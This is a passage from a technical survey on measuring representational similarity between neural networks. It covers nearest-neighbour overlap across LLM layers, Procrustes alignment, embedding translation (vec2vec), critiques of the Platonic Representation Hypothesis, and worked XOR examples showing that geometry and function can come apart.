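For a text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of their ten nearest neighbours. Layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma shared six. Layers 10 and 30 of Llama shared none, so the agreement between the two models did not come from an obvious resemblance that appears in every layer. Many of the neighbours in the earlier pair of layers ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. Wolfram and Schein found no such surface feature for the later pair.

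They then compared every layer of one model with every layer of another. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and Gemma-2-9B has 42, so this pair gives a table of 1,344 scores. The highest scores lay near the table's diagonal, which means that layers at similar relative depths resembled each other most. The best match for a middle layer was about as good as the best match for an early or late one.

The correspondence between layers is not exactly proportional. In a comparison of the 80-layer Llama-3.1-70B with the 32-layer Mistral-7B, the early layers matched almost one to one, but many of the larger model's middle layers corresponded to only a few in the smaller model.

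Adjacent layers of a transformer resemble each other because of the residual stream, so the scores in a table are not independent. Wolfram and Schein therefore rebuilt each table from randomly chosen 5-by-5 blocks of its scores, which preserved the resemblance between adjacent layers but removed the diagonal. For every pair of models, fewer than 0.5% of the rebuilt tables had a diagonal as strong as the original's. With 10-by-10 blocks, fewer than 1.6% did.

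The pattern depends on the texts. With random strings of letters, numbers and punctuation, early and late layers resembled each other across models, but the diagonal disappeared. These layers grouped strings by their last few characters, so a string ending in "Uc" was close to others with the same ending. A high overlap can therefore come from a superficial feature of the input. When one model received English book passages and the other German translations, the overlap was lower and the diagonal was weak.

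### Fitting a rotation between two models

Neighbour lists cannot show how far apart two models' vectors are for a single text. Measuring that distance requires shared coordinates, and one way to get them is to rotate one model's activation space onto the other's. Before rotating, we subtract each column's mean from both representation matrices and, if the models have different widths, add columns of zeros to the narrower matrix.

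Let X and Y be the resulting matrices, with n rows and p columns each. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the orthogonal matrix Q that minimizes

‖X − YQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(QᵀYᵀX).

A rotation does not change the length of Y, so only the last term depends on Q, and we need to make the trace as large as possible. The singular value decomposition writes YᵀX as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is a diagonal matrix of non-negative numbers σᵢ, the singular values. The trace then equals the sum of zᵢᵢσᵢ, where zᵢᵢ are the diagonal entries of Z = VᵀQᵀU. Since Z is orthogonal, none of its entries can exceed 1. The trace is therefore largest when Z is the identity matrix, which gives

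Q = UVᵀ.

For example, suppose three texts have the activations 2, 1 and −3 in a model of width 1. In a model of width 2, they have the activation vectors (1.2, 1.6), (0.6, 0.8) and (−1.8, −2.4). Padding turns the narrow model's activations into (2, 0), (1, 0) and (−3, 0). The two vectors for the first text are then 1.79 apart. The matrix YᵀX has the rows (8.4, 11.2) and (0, 0), with singular values 14 and 0. One solution for Q has the rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). This rotation turns (2, 0) into (1.2, 1.6) and matches the other two texts exactly.

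The position of the zeros makes no difference here, because the rotation can move them.

Williams and colleagues generalized this method into a family of distances called shape metrics. The researcher chooses how to prepare the activations and which maps to allow, and the distance is what remains after the best allowed map:

d(X, Y) = min over T in G of ‖X − YT‖.

G is the set of allowed maps. If it contains only permutations, the distance compares single units matched one to one. If it contains all orthogonal matrices, the distance is the Procrustes distance. Another distance in this family first rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, then fits a rotation. Like CCA, it is unchanged by any invertible linear map of the activations. A parameter between 0 and 1 controls the amount of rescaling.

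These distances satisfy the triangle inequality, provided that the maps in G preserve lengths and that one can combine and reverse them without leaving G. To see why, let T₁ be the best map from Y to X, and T₂ the best map from Z to Y. Applying T₂ and then T₁ is an allowed way to map Z to X, though perhaps not the best, so

d(X, Z) ≤ ‖X − ZT₂T₁‖ ≤ ‖X − YT₁‖ + ‖YT₁ − ZT₂T₁‖ = d(X, Y) + d(Y, Z).

The last step holds because T₁ preserves lengths. As with the soft matching distance, two models close to a third cannot be far from each other, which makes it safer to sort a large collection of models into groups. Linear regression gives no such guarantee, and its score can change when we swap the two models.

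### Testing the map on new inputs

A flexible map can make unrelated activations agree, as an invertible linear map can when a layer has as many units as there are inputs. Suppose two texts have the vectors (1,0) and (0,1) in one model and (3,1) and (−2,5) in another. The matrix with rows (3,1) and (−2,5) maps the first model's vectors exactly to the second's. This fit is no evidence that the models are related, but a third text can test the map. If the third text's vector in the first model is (1,1), the matrix predicts (1,6) in the second. If the actual vector is (0,−4), the prediction is wrong.

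A rotation is less flexible because it can't change a vector's length, so it can't turn (1,0) into (3,1), which is 3.16 times as long. But it can still overfit when there are few texts, for the same reason that unrelated wide layers get high CKA scores. In 4,096 dimensions, the average cosine between two unrelated sets of 100 random vectors is about 0.99 after the best rotation. With 100,000 vectors in each set, it is about 0.17. For vectors not used in the fit, it is 0 on average in both cases.

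Researchers therefore fit the map on some inputs and report its accuracy on others. Williams and colleagues found that more flexible alignments also needed more inputs before the measured distance stabilized. The mutual nearest neighbours method doesn't fit a map, so it avoids this kind of overfitting.

### One shared space for many models

Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, rotate the representations of 12 language models into one shared space. They pad every representation matrix to the width of the widest model and average the matrices to get a template. They then rotate each matrix onto the template, average the rotated matrices to get a new template, and repeat until the template stops changing. Rotating the models onto one another in pairs would take 66 separate fits, and the results would lie in different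 coordinate systems.

They apply the same rotations to new inputs without refitting. They can then calculate the average cosine between different models' vectors for a single input. Unlike CKA or a count of shared neighbours, this consistency score does not depend on which other inputs are in the test set.

The method was tested on 12 models from the OpenLLaMA, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For each of 300 held-out six-word sentences, the test took one model's vector and searched for the nearest vector in another model. The success rate is how often that nearest vector belonged to the same sentence, averaged over the other models. It ranged from 55% for Qwen2.5-1.5B to 97% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Random guessing would succeed 0.33% of the time.

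In the shared space, the same coordinate in two models had an average correlation of only about 0.5 across sentences, so each accounted for roughly a quarter of the other's variance. Recognizing a sentence among 300 takes much less agreement than reproducing its vector.

The most consistent sentences described everyday actions and places in simple words. Scientific statements, fragments and leftovers from web pages were the least consistent. After controlling for other properties, consistency correlated weakly with how predictable a sentence was to a language model (0.19) and how easily people could picture it (0.14).

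Saha and colleagues also mapped activations from two language models and two vision models into one space, using 800 images and their captions to fit the rotations. On a separate set of 200 pairs, the method found the right image for a caption 54.0% of the time, compared with 52.5% for CLIP, a model trained on matched images and captions. It found the right caption for an image 41.5% of the time, compared with 58.0% for CLIP. Although none of the four models had been trained on matched pairs, rotations fitted to a few hundred examples were enough to reveal considerable agreement between their activation spaces.

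A rotation may not work on inputs unlike those used to fit it. When Saha and colleagues left a category of images out of the fit, its consistency scores were largely unrelated to those from a fit that included it. Testing a rotation on held-out inputs from the same collection is therefore a weaker test than using inputs of a new kind.

### Translating between text-embedding models

An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, and search engines use these vectors to find texts with similar meanings. A database of vectors from one model normally can't be searched with vectors from another because, as with activations, the two models' vectors may have different widths and their coordinates are arbitrary.

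Relative representations, which Moschella and colleagues proposed in 2022, replace each vector with a list of its similarities to the vectors of a fixed set of inputs, called anchors. For example, one model might give two anchors the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a new text the vector (0.6, 0.8). A wider model might give the same anchors the vectors (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0) and the text the vector (0, 0.8, 0.6). In both models, the text's cosine similarities to the anchors are 0.6 and 0.8, so its relative representation is the same.

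The new lists are equally long because both models use the same anchors. Position 5 in each list is the similarity to the fifth anchor, so subtracting one list from the other makes sense. Rotating a model's vectors or scaling them by a positive number does not change the lists, but stretching the space in one direction does. With too few anchors, different vectors can end up with the same list. The method also requires running the same anchor texts through both models, which is impossible with only a database of vectors from an unknown model.

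Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, removed that requirement with a method called vec2vec. It learns to translate between two collections of embeddings that come from different texts. One small network per model carries its vectors into a common space, a shared network processes them there, and another small network per model carries them back out. Training combines four goals:

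- A second set of networks tries to tell translated vectors from real ones, and the translator learns to make this impossible.
- A vector that enters the common space and returns to its own model should come back unchanged.
- A vector translated to the other model and back should also return to where it started.
- The inner products between vectors should stay the same after translation.

Without matched texts, only the shape of each collection can guide the translation. If the vectors were spread evenly in all directions, every rotation would look equally good and the method could not work. Its success is therefore stronger evidence of a shared structure than a map fitted to matched pairs. But vec2vec is nonlinear, so the two spaces need not be rotations of each other. (A later method, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), uses linear transformations.)

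Jha and colleagues trained each translator on a million texts per model from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries and Wikipedia passages. They then checked how often a translated vector was closer to the right text's vector than to any of 8,191 others. They also tried this without translating the vectors first, and repeated the test on medical records with the translators trained on Wikipedia passages. The table gives five of the 20 directions they tested, all between embeddings with 768 coordinates:

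| Translation | Cosine, untranslated | Right text closest, untranslated | Cosine, translated | Right text closest, translated | Right text closest, medical records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR to GTE | 0.04 | 0% | 0.87 | 93% | 12% |
| GTR to E5 | 0.03 | 0% | 0.83 | 84% | 1% |
| Granite to Stella | 0.01 | 0% | 0.79 | 98% | 13% |
| GTE to Stella | 0.56 | 100% | 0.89 | 100% | 100% |
| GTE to E5 | 0.68 | 100% | 0.87 | 99% | 54% |

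In the first three rows, comparing the raw vectors was no better than guessing, despite their equal width. In the last two rows, which involve GTE, Stella and E5, it identified the right text almost every time. These models are all based on BERT, and the raw comparison probably worked because they descend from the same trained weights and so kept much of BERT's coordinate system, as a fine-tuned model does. Translating from GTE to E5 gave slightly worse results than comparing the raw vectors, lowering the right text from first place to an average rank of 5.

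The cosines can be misleading. When translating from GTR to E5, a baseline that matched the two sets of vectors almost at random also reached an average cosine of 0.83, because E5's vectors all point in similar directions. On medical records, vec2vec still reached a cosine of 0.82 for this pair, although it found the right record only 1% of the time. How often a method finds the right text among many is therefore more informative than its average cosine.

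The medical results also show that a translation learned on one kind of text may fail on another. Training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times for each pair and kept the best result.

### The claim that models converge

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is that neural networks' representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality as the networks become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. One piece of evidence was that larger language models had higher similarity scores with vision models when the language models were given captions and the vision models were given the matching pictures.

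Some of this increase was an artefact. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that larger models are usually wider and deeper. Greater width raises CKA when there are few inputs. Greater depth gives more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers commonly report the highest score among them. A 32-layer model and a 24-layer model have 768 pairs, so the highest score will be well above the average even if the models have nothing in common.

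Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the images. They used the same shuffle for every layer, recorded the highest score, and repeated this many times. If s is the real score and τ is the score that only 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed, the calibrated score is

(s − τ)/(1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. A score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.125.

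Gröger and colleagues repeated the earlier comparison with 1,024 image–caption pairs and 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For the Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but for mutual nearest neighbours it stayed near 0.85. The researchers concluded that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them. This claim is weaker than the original one, because different geometries can have the same neighbours.

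*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that either of two differences between the measures could explain the results of this comparison. Mutual nearest neighbours is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and uses them. The paper therefore adds a global measure that ignores distances. This measure connects all the inputs in each model with the shortest possible set of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counts how many links two models share. In the example with five texts, model P's tree has the links 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5. Model Q's has 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 1–5, so the trees share three of four links.

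On the same 204 pairs of models, the shared links generally increased with model size, as the shared neighbours did. The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.968. Some agreement is expected because a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, so the tree is only partly a test of global structure.

You and colleagues then gave each shared neighbour or link less weight if its length differed between the models. The table shows how much of the original score remained as they made this penalty stricter:

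| Weight of a pair whose distances differ by 10% | Neighbour score remaining | Tree score remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter penalty must lower the scores, so the decline alone proves little. But the scores' increase with model size also became weaker, for both neighbours and links. The results of both papers therefore support growing agreement about which inputs belong together, but provide no strong evidence of growing agreement about distances.

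The activations of different language models can also be somewhat similar before training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found an average CKA of 0.612 between trained models but 0.864 between models with random weights. Even an untrained transformer tends to give similar vectors to texts that share many tokens. Shuffling the texts does not reveal this, because it destroys that similarity too. Comparisons between language models therefore need untrained models as a second baseline.

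Despite these numbers, training may still add to what the models have in common. Saha and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the sentences on which untrained language models agreed and the sentences on which trained models agreed. Wolfram and Schein's diagonal pattern is also hard to explain by shared tokens alone, because different layers of the same model had different neighbours for the same texts.

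The agreement that training produces between models may come from the texts rather than from the world they describe. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models with related concepts and with synonyms that looked different. Related concepts clustered reliably in three models, but synonyms did so only in Mistral. The paper suggests that how often words appear together in training data explains this better than a shared grasp of meaning, but it leaves the question open.

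Even perfect agreement would not show what the models represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structures do not prove that models represent the same reality, because the models could have picked up the same spurious correlations. Fodor and Lepore made a similar objection to Churchland long before anyone compared language models this way.

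## Networks that compute the same function with different geometry

Reorderings and rotations don't affect a comparison of Gram matrices, but rescaling a single ReLU unit can change the result without changing the network's output. Theiss and colleagues worked out how large such changes can be. They found that two networks with exactly the same function can have almost unrelated Gram matrices, and that two networks with different functions can have almost the same one. Their main example has only four inputs, so we can check it by hand.

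### Six networks for the XOR task

XOR ("exclusive or") labels a pair of inputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Here each input is −1 or 1. No weighted sum of the two inputs separates the labels, so a network needs a hidden layer, and two ReLU units are enough.

Theiss and colleagues trained 1,000 such two-unit networks from different random weights, and 296 of them reached almost zero error. Disregarding the order of the units and the free rescaling of ReLU units, these networks formed six groups. Each group has a simple representative, which Theiss and colleagues number from 1 to 6. Solutions 1 to 3, the diagonal family, depend only on the difference between the two inputs. Solutions 4 to 6, the anti-diagonal family, depend only on their sum. The table gives the activation vectors of three solutions, in multiples of √2:

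| Input | Label | Solution 1 | Solution 2 | Solution 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1,−1) | 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1,−1) | 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| (−1,1) | 1 | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (1,1) | 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (2, 1) |

Solution 1 doubles its first activation, subtracts the second and adds a constant. Solution 4 subtracts twice its second activation and a constant from the first. Both classify all four inputs correctly, but they compute different functions. For the input (0,0), which was not in the training data, the diagonal solutions predict label 0 and the anti-diagonal ones predict label 1.

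The two families also discard different information. Solution 1 gives both inputs with label 0 the same activation vector, so they can't be distinguished using its hidden layer. Solution 4 gives those inputs different vectors but maps both inputs with label 1 to the same one.

### Same function, different Gram matrix

Theiss and colleagues compare two Gram matrices by correlating the entries above their diagonals. Four inputs give six such entries per matrix, and the correlation for solutions 1 and 4 is −0.03.

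Now suppose we add a third hidden unit to solution 1. The new unit is a copy of solution 4's first unit with its incoming weights and bias tripled, and its output weight is 0. It therefore has no effect on the output for any input, but it does contribute to the Gram matrix:

| Pair of inputs | Solution 1 | Solution 1 with the extra unit | Solution 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1,−1) and (1,−1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
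| (−1,−1) and (−1,1) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| (−1,−1) and (1,1) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| (1,−1) and (−1,1) | 0 | 18 | 2 |
| (1,−1) and (1,1) | 0 | 36 | 4 |
| (−1,1) and (1,1) | 4 | 40 | 4 |

The wider network computes exactly the same function as solution 1, but their Gram matrices have a correlation of only 0.08. The wider network's Gram matrix has a correlation of 0.99 with that of solution 4, which computes a different function. Linear CKA shows the same pattern, with values of 0.14 for the first pair and 0.97 for the second.

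Theiss and colleagues call this a double dissociation because geometry can change while function stays the same, and function can change while geometry stays nearly the same. Braun, Grant and Saxe had proved a similar result for linear networks in 2025.

Two networks with the same geometry can compute different functions. This is the less surprising finding, because a Gram matrix contains no information about the output weights. Two networks can also compute the same function with different geometry, which is more troublesome for someone who concludes from a low similarity score that the networks work differently.

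### Adding, duplicating and rescaling units

A one-hidden-layer network has many function-preserving changes, and Theiss and colleagues proved that a broad class of them acts on the activations in only three ways:

- Addition introduces new units whose effects on the output cancel. Two identical units with output weights 1 and −1 cancel, and so does a single unit with output weight 0.
- Duplication replaces a unit with several copies whose output weights add up to the original one.
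- Scaling multiplies a unit's activation by a factor and divides its output weight by the same factor, as ReLU units allow.

The Gram matrix is a sum of one table per unit, so adding a unit adds a table, while duplicating or scaling a unit changes how much its table contributes to the sum. Duplication works for any nonlinearity, so it can change a network's geometry even if the units don't allow rescaling.

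Network A from the first section shows how much duplication alone can do. If two copies replace its third unit, each with the full activation and half the output weight, the output stays the same, but the CKA between the new network and A falls to 0.97 on the three original inputs. With more copies, it falls further:

| Copies of the third unit | Output weight of each copy | CKA with network A |
|---|---|---|
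| 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | −1/2 | 0.97 |
| 3 | −1/3 | 0.93 |
| 10 | −1/10 | 0.80 |
| 100 | −1/100 | 0.72 |

The score approaches 0.71, which is the CKA between network A and its third unit alone. With so many copies, the first two units have almost no influence on the Gram matrix, although the output still depends on them as much as before.

The function still limits the geometry somewhat. In any ReLU network that these operations can produce from A, each of A's three units must remain, either as a scaled copy or as a copy with the signs of all its incoming weights reversed. Theiss and colleagues call the part of the Gram matrix that comes from such units essential and the rest auxiliary. In the widened XOR network, the auxiliary part comes from the added unit and is large enough to hide the essential part.

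### Why the range grows with width

Adding a unit whose weights are all zero changes neither a network's output nor its Gram matrix. Every Gram matrix possible for a function at one width is therefore possible at the next width too. For ReLU networks, Theiss and colleagues proved that if we compare the Gram matrix with a fixed reference, such as one from brain recordings, the range of possible scores grows strictly with every added unit until it reaches its maximum.

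That maximum range is the same for every function and depends only on the nonlinearity, the inputs and the reference. If the reference comes from another ReLU network given the same inputs, the highest possible score is always 1, because a wide enough network can include that network's units with canceling output weights and scale them up until they dominate its activations.

For high-dimensional inputs such as images, the range is usually as large as possible. If the number of inputs is at most the number of input dimensions plus one, correlations arbitrarily close to 1 and to −1 are generally possible with any reference. For P inputs, P(P−1)/2 − 1 units beyond the smallest possible width are enough to reach this full range with any reference. That is 44 extra units for 10 images and 258,839 for 720, but a few extra units may already change the score a great deal, as in the XOR example.

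This result also bears on the contravariance principle, one explanation for why separately trained networks resemble each other. According to the principle, harder tasks have fewer solutions, so networks that learn them should become more alike. Theiss and colleagues object that researchers usually make networks larger as tasks become harder, and the extra width allows more geometries. Task difficulty therefore can't explain the resemblance by itself.

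### The smallest weights

One reply is that training does not sample at random from the networks that compute the same function. For example, nobody expects training to produce a large unit with an output weight of exactly zero. If training tends toward certain solutions, the geometry of trained networks could be much more informative than the range of possible networks suggests.

Theiss and colleagues studied one such preference, for the network with the smallest sum of squared weights and biases. Weight decay, a common part of training, pushes networks in this direction. Rescaling a ReLU unit changes the lengths of its incoming weight vector (including the bias) and its outgoing weight vector, but not the product p of the two lengths. The sum of the squared lengths is smallest, at 2p, when both lengths equal √p.

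This rule removes the freedom to add and rescale units. An added unit that has no effect on the output only increases the sum of squared weights, so its weights must be zero. A unit can still be split into copies, but the smallest-norm copies together make the same contribution to the Gram matrix as the single unit would. In network A, for example, the third unit has two incoming weights of 1 and an output weight of −1, so its squared weights add up to 3. Splitting it into two full copies with halved output weights raises the sum to 4.5. Optimally rescaling the single unit lowers the sum to 2.83, and so does splitting it into two suitably scaled copies.

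The rule weights each unit's table to match the unit's contribution to the function. The products p for A's three units are 1, 2 and √2. Relative to the original network, the rule leaves the first unit's table unchanged, doubles the second and multiplies the third by 0.71.

The smallest-norm geometry is not always unique, because ReLU units can also be reversed. Since ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z), reversing all the incoming weights of a unit changes the output only by a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. If several units change in this way, those differences can cancel. Network A has this property. The following four units compute the same function for every input:

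| Unit | What the unit receives | Output weight | Activation on the three original inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | minus the first input | 1 | zero on all three |
| Second | the second input | 1 | zero on (1,0), one on the other two |
| Third | minus the second input | 1 | zero on all three |
| Fourth | minus the sum of both inputs | −1 | zero on all three |

When this network and A are each rescaled to minimize the sum of squared weights, both reach about 8.83, and no equivalent network in the class has a smaller sum. But this network gives the inputs (0,1) and (1,1) the same activation vector, while A gives them different ones. The CKA between the two rescaled networks is 0.88. Theiss and colleagues give a similar example with a tent-shaped function of one input, which has two smallest-norm geometries at widths 3 to 5 and a continuous range of them from width 6 up.

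They also proved that one condition rules this out. Multiplying each distinct direction of incoming weights that the function requires by its total output weight gives one matrix per direction. If a network has enough units to reach the smallest norm, and these matrices are linearly independent, then all smallest-norm ReLU networks in the class have the same Gram matrix, even at larger widths. All six XOR solutions satisfy the condition, but Network A does not, because its three matrices are (1,0), (0,2) and (−1,−1), and three vectors in a plane can't be linearly independent.

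The XOR experiment provides some evidence that training reaches certain solutions more often than others. Solutions 2 and 5, whose units have opposite incoming weights, accounted for 83 and 88 of the 296 successful networks, while each of the other four accounted for 25 to 34. The two families were about equally common, with 140 networks in the diagonal family and 156 in the anti-diagonal family. We should expect a nearly even split, because reversing the signs of the first input and the output turns a solution from one family into a solution from the other, and the random starting weights were equally likely to have either sign.

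All these proofs concern networks with one hidden layer. Deeper networks contain such layers, so a researcher can make the same changes within them, but Theiss and colleagues did not study changes that involve several layers. They also don't claim that their operations cover every pair of networks with the same function. They built the wide networks in their XOR example rather than training them, so the example shows that such networks can exist, but not how often training produces them.

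### Inputs with a symmetry

The geometry can also vary among trained networks that have no useless or duplicated units. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) studies inputs with a symmetry, such as directions on a circle, where no direction is special.

Their simplest network has four ReLU units whose preferred directions are 90 degrees apart. Each unit's activation is the cosine of the angle between the input and the unit's preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative. The network reconstructs the input by multiplying each unit's preferred direction by its activation and adding the results. The four directions can be rotated together by any angle, and the reconstruction is still exact.

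Suppose the inputs are the directions right, up, left and down. If the preferred directions match them, each input activates one unit at 1, so the inner product of any two different activation vectors is 0. If we turn all the preferred directions by 45 degrees, each input activates two units at 0.71 each. Neighbouring inputs then share one active unit, so their activation vectors have an inner product of 0.5. Both networks reconstruct every input perfectly, but their CKA on these four inputs is 0.82.

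Rotating the preferred directions changes which activation vector each input produces, and this change is generally not a rotation of the activation space. The Gram matrix stays the same for all inputs only if some orthogonal transformation of the activations has the same effect. Networks designed to respect a symmetry can have this property by construction, but ordinary networks need not have it.

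Choosing the smallest weights does not determine the angle, because every starting angle in the network with four units gives the same sum of squared weights, 8. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained such networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and weight decay. Different runs ended at different angles, and when training continued, the angle kept drifting and the Gram matrix changed with it.

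More units reduce the effect. If each unit responds to half the circle and the number of units n is a multiple of four, the inner product between suitably chosen inputs, after scaling their vectors to length 1, varies by at most (2/n) tan(π/n). This is 0.5 for 4 units, 0.10 for 8 and 0.025 for 16. But the effect remains large if each unit responds to a narrower range of directions, and training can also reduce the effective number of units. In one experiment, noisy SGD gradually aligned 15 units into four groups, each sharing a direction. In another, a penalty on activations left only four units active, and it did not fix the starting angle either.

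The same effect appeared in networks trained on images. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 networks to reconstruct 180 rotated versions of a handwritten Japanese character. They estimated each network's starting angle from its units' responses and compared networks that had 15 active units. Pairs of networks with a larger difference in angle had a lower CKA (correlation −0.91). The reconstruction error was almost uncorrelated with the angle (0.03).

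This argument applies to tasks that treat all directions alike. If upright images have a special role in the task, the angle can affect performance, and a difference in Gram matrices may matter. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also found that the Gram matrices of three standard image models change when all the test images start from a different rotation, but they did not show that these changes leave the models' function unchanged.

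### High RSA scores from different features

In all these cases, a low score can exaggerate the difference between two networks. A high score can also mislead, because two systems can use different features of their inputs and still have similar tables of distances. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) calls this a mimic effect. For example, one system might sort objects by shininess and another by shape. If the shiny objects in the test set are also round, the two tables will be similar.

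To demonstrate the effect, they trained the image classifier VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 in the usual way and measured how far apart it placed the ten classes. They then added a single coloured pixel to every training image, in a position that identified the class, and trained more networks on these images. In one condition, they chose the positions so that classes far apart in the first network also had pixels far apart in the image.

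The networks trained with the pixel relied on it, classifying images perfectly when it was present but performing near chance when it was absent. The normal network performed equally well in both cases. Yet on images with the pixel, the RSA score between the normal network and the network whose pixel positions matched the class distances was about as high as between two normally trained networks. The score was much lower when the positions did not match.

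Dujmović and colleagues repeated the experiment with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a brain area involved in recognizing objects. They added a small patch to the images and arranged its positions to match the distances in the recordings. A network that relied entirely on the patch matched the macaque data as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs did.

The matching positions were deliberate, so the experiments don't show how often this happens by accident. Dujmović and colleagues argue that such accidents are plausible in ordinary datasets because the categories form hierarchies. Dogs and cats resemble each other more than either resembles an aeroplane in shape, colour and texture. Networks that each use only one of these features could therefore produce similar tables, even if they use different ones.

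Changing the test images can expose the problem. When the pixel was removed from them, the RSA scores between the normal network and the others were low. But a researcher has to suspect a particular feature before removing it, and natural images contain many candidates.

### Comparing what a decoder can use

If geometry is an unreliable guide to function, one could instead compare what each layer makes available to the rest of a network. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, measure this with respect to a chosen class of decoders, such as all linear classifiers. A decoder predicts some target, for example a label, from a layer's activations. The usable information in a layer is the reduction in prediction error that the best decoder in the class achieves by seeing the activations:

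usable information = H(target) − H(target | activations).

Here H is the lowest average error (cross-entropy) that any decoder in the class can reach, first without the activations and then with them.

XOR shows why the class of decoders matters. The two inputs determine the label, but a linear decoder can do no better than guessing from them, so they contain 0 bits of linearly usable information about it. The hidden layers of solutions 1 and 4 each contain 1 bit, the maximum for two equally common labels. A linear decoder given both layers would do no better than with either one alone, so the layers count as equivalent for this task, even though the correlation between their Gram matrices is −0.03.

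Almudévar and Ortega use model stitching, which fits a map from one network's layer to another's and then runs the rest of the second network on the result. They divide the combined network's accuracy by the second network's original accuracy. They do this in both directions and take the lower score, because one layer may contain information that the other has lost.

To compare everything in two layers, not just what one task needs, they predict each layer's activations from the other's. The score for each direction is the share of variance that the best allowed map explains, and they again use the lower of the two scores. For XOR solution 1 and its widened copy, dropping the extra unit recovers solution 1 perfectly. In the other direction, even the most flexible map explains only 13% of the variance, because solution 1 has merged two inputs that the extra unit separates. The two hidden layers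 therefore contain different information, although both networks use the same part of it to produce their outputs.

Allowing a larger class of maps can raise this score but never lower it. Solutions 1 and 2, from the same family, score 0.88 if we allow only rotations and overall scaling, and 1 if we allow any linear map plus a constant. The two scores measure similarity under different classes of maps, so neither is the correct similarity.

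Almudévar and Ortega tested these ideas on 58 image classifiers, with 12,459 comparisons between layers. In fully connected networks, CKA and RSA closely followed the score based on rotation and scaling (R² of 0.94 and 0.91). Layers with very similar activations almost always supported the same task, but many pairs with dissimilar activations did too. Layers were more interchangeable when the networks had to name one of 20 broad categories instead of one of 100 classes.

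Almudévar and Ortega's finding that similar activations imply similar function is compatible with the double dissociation. They call two layers functionally similar if decoders can get the same information from both. Theiss and colleagues define function as the output a network computes with its output weights. Two networks with identical hidden layers but different output weights are therefore equivalent by the first definition and different by the second.

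Under the proposal, the researcher must choose a task and a class of decoders, which Almudévar and Ortega regard as an advantage. Training the maps adds noise, and the maps need testing on new inputs. The experiments covered only image classifiers trained with labels, compared only networks of the same broad type, and included no transformers. The result also depends on the choice of inputs. On images that contain Dujmović and colleagues' diagnostic pixel, both the normal network and the one that relies on the pixel provide the label, so a comparison based on that task would again find them similar.
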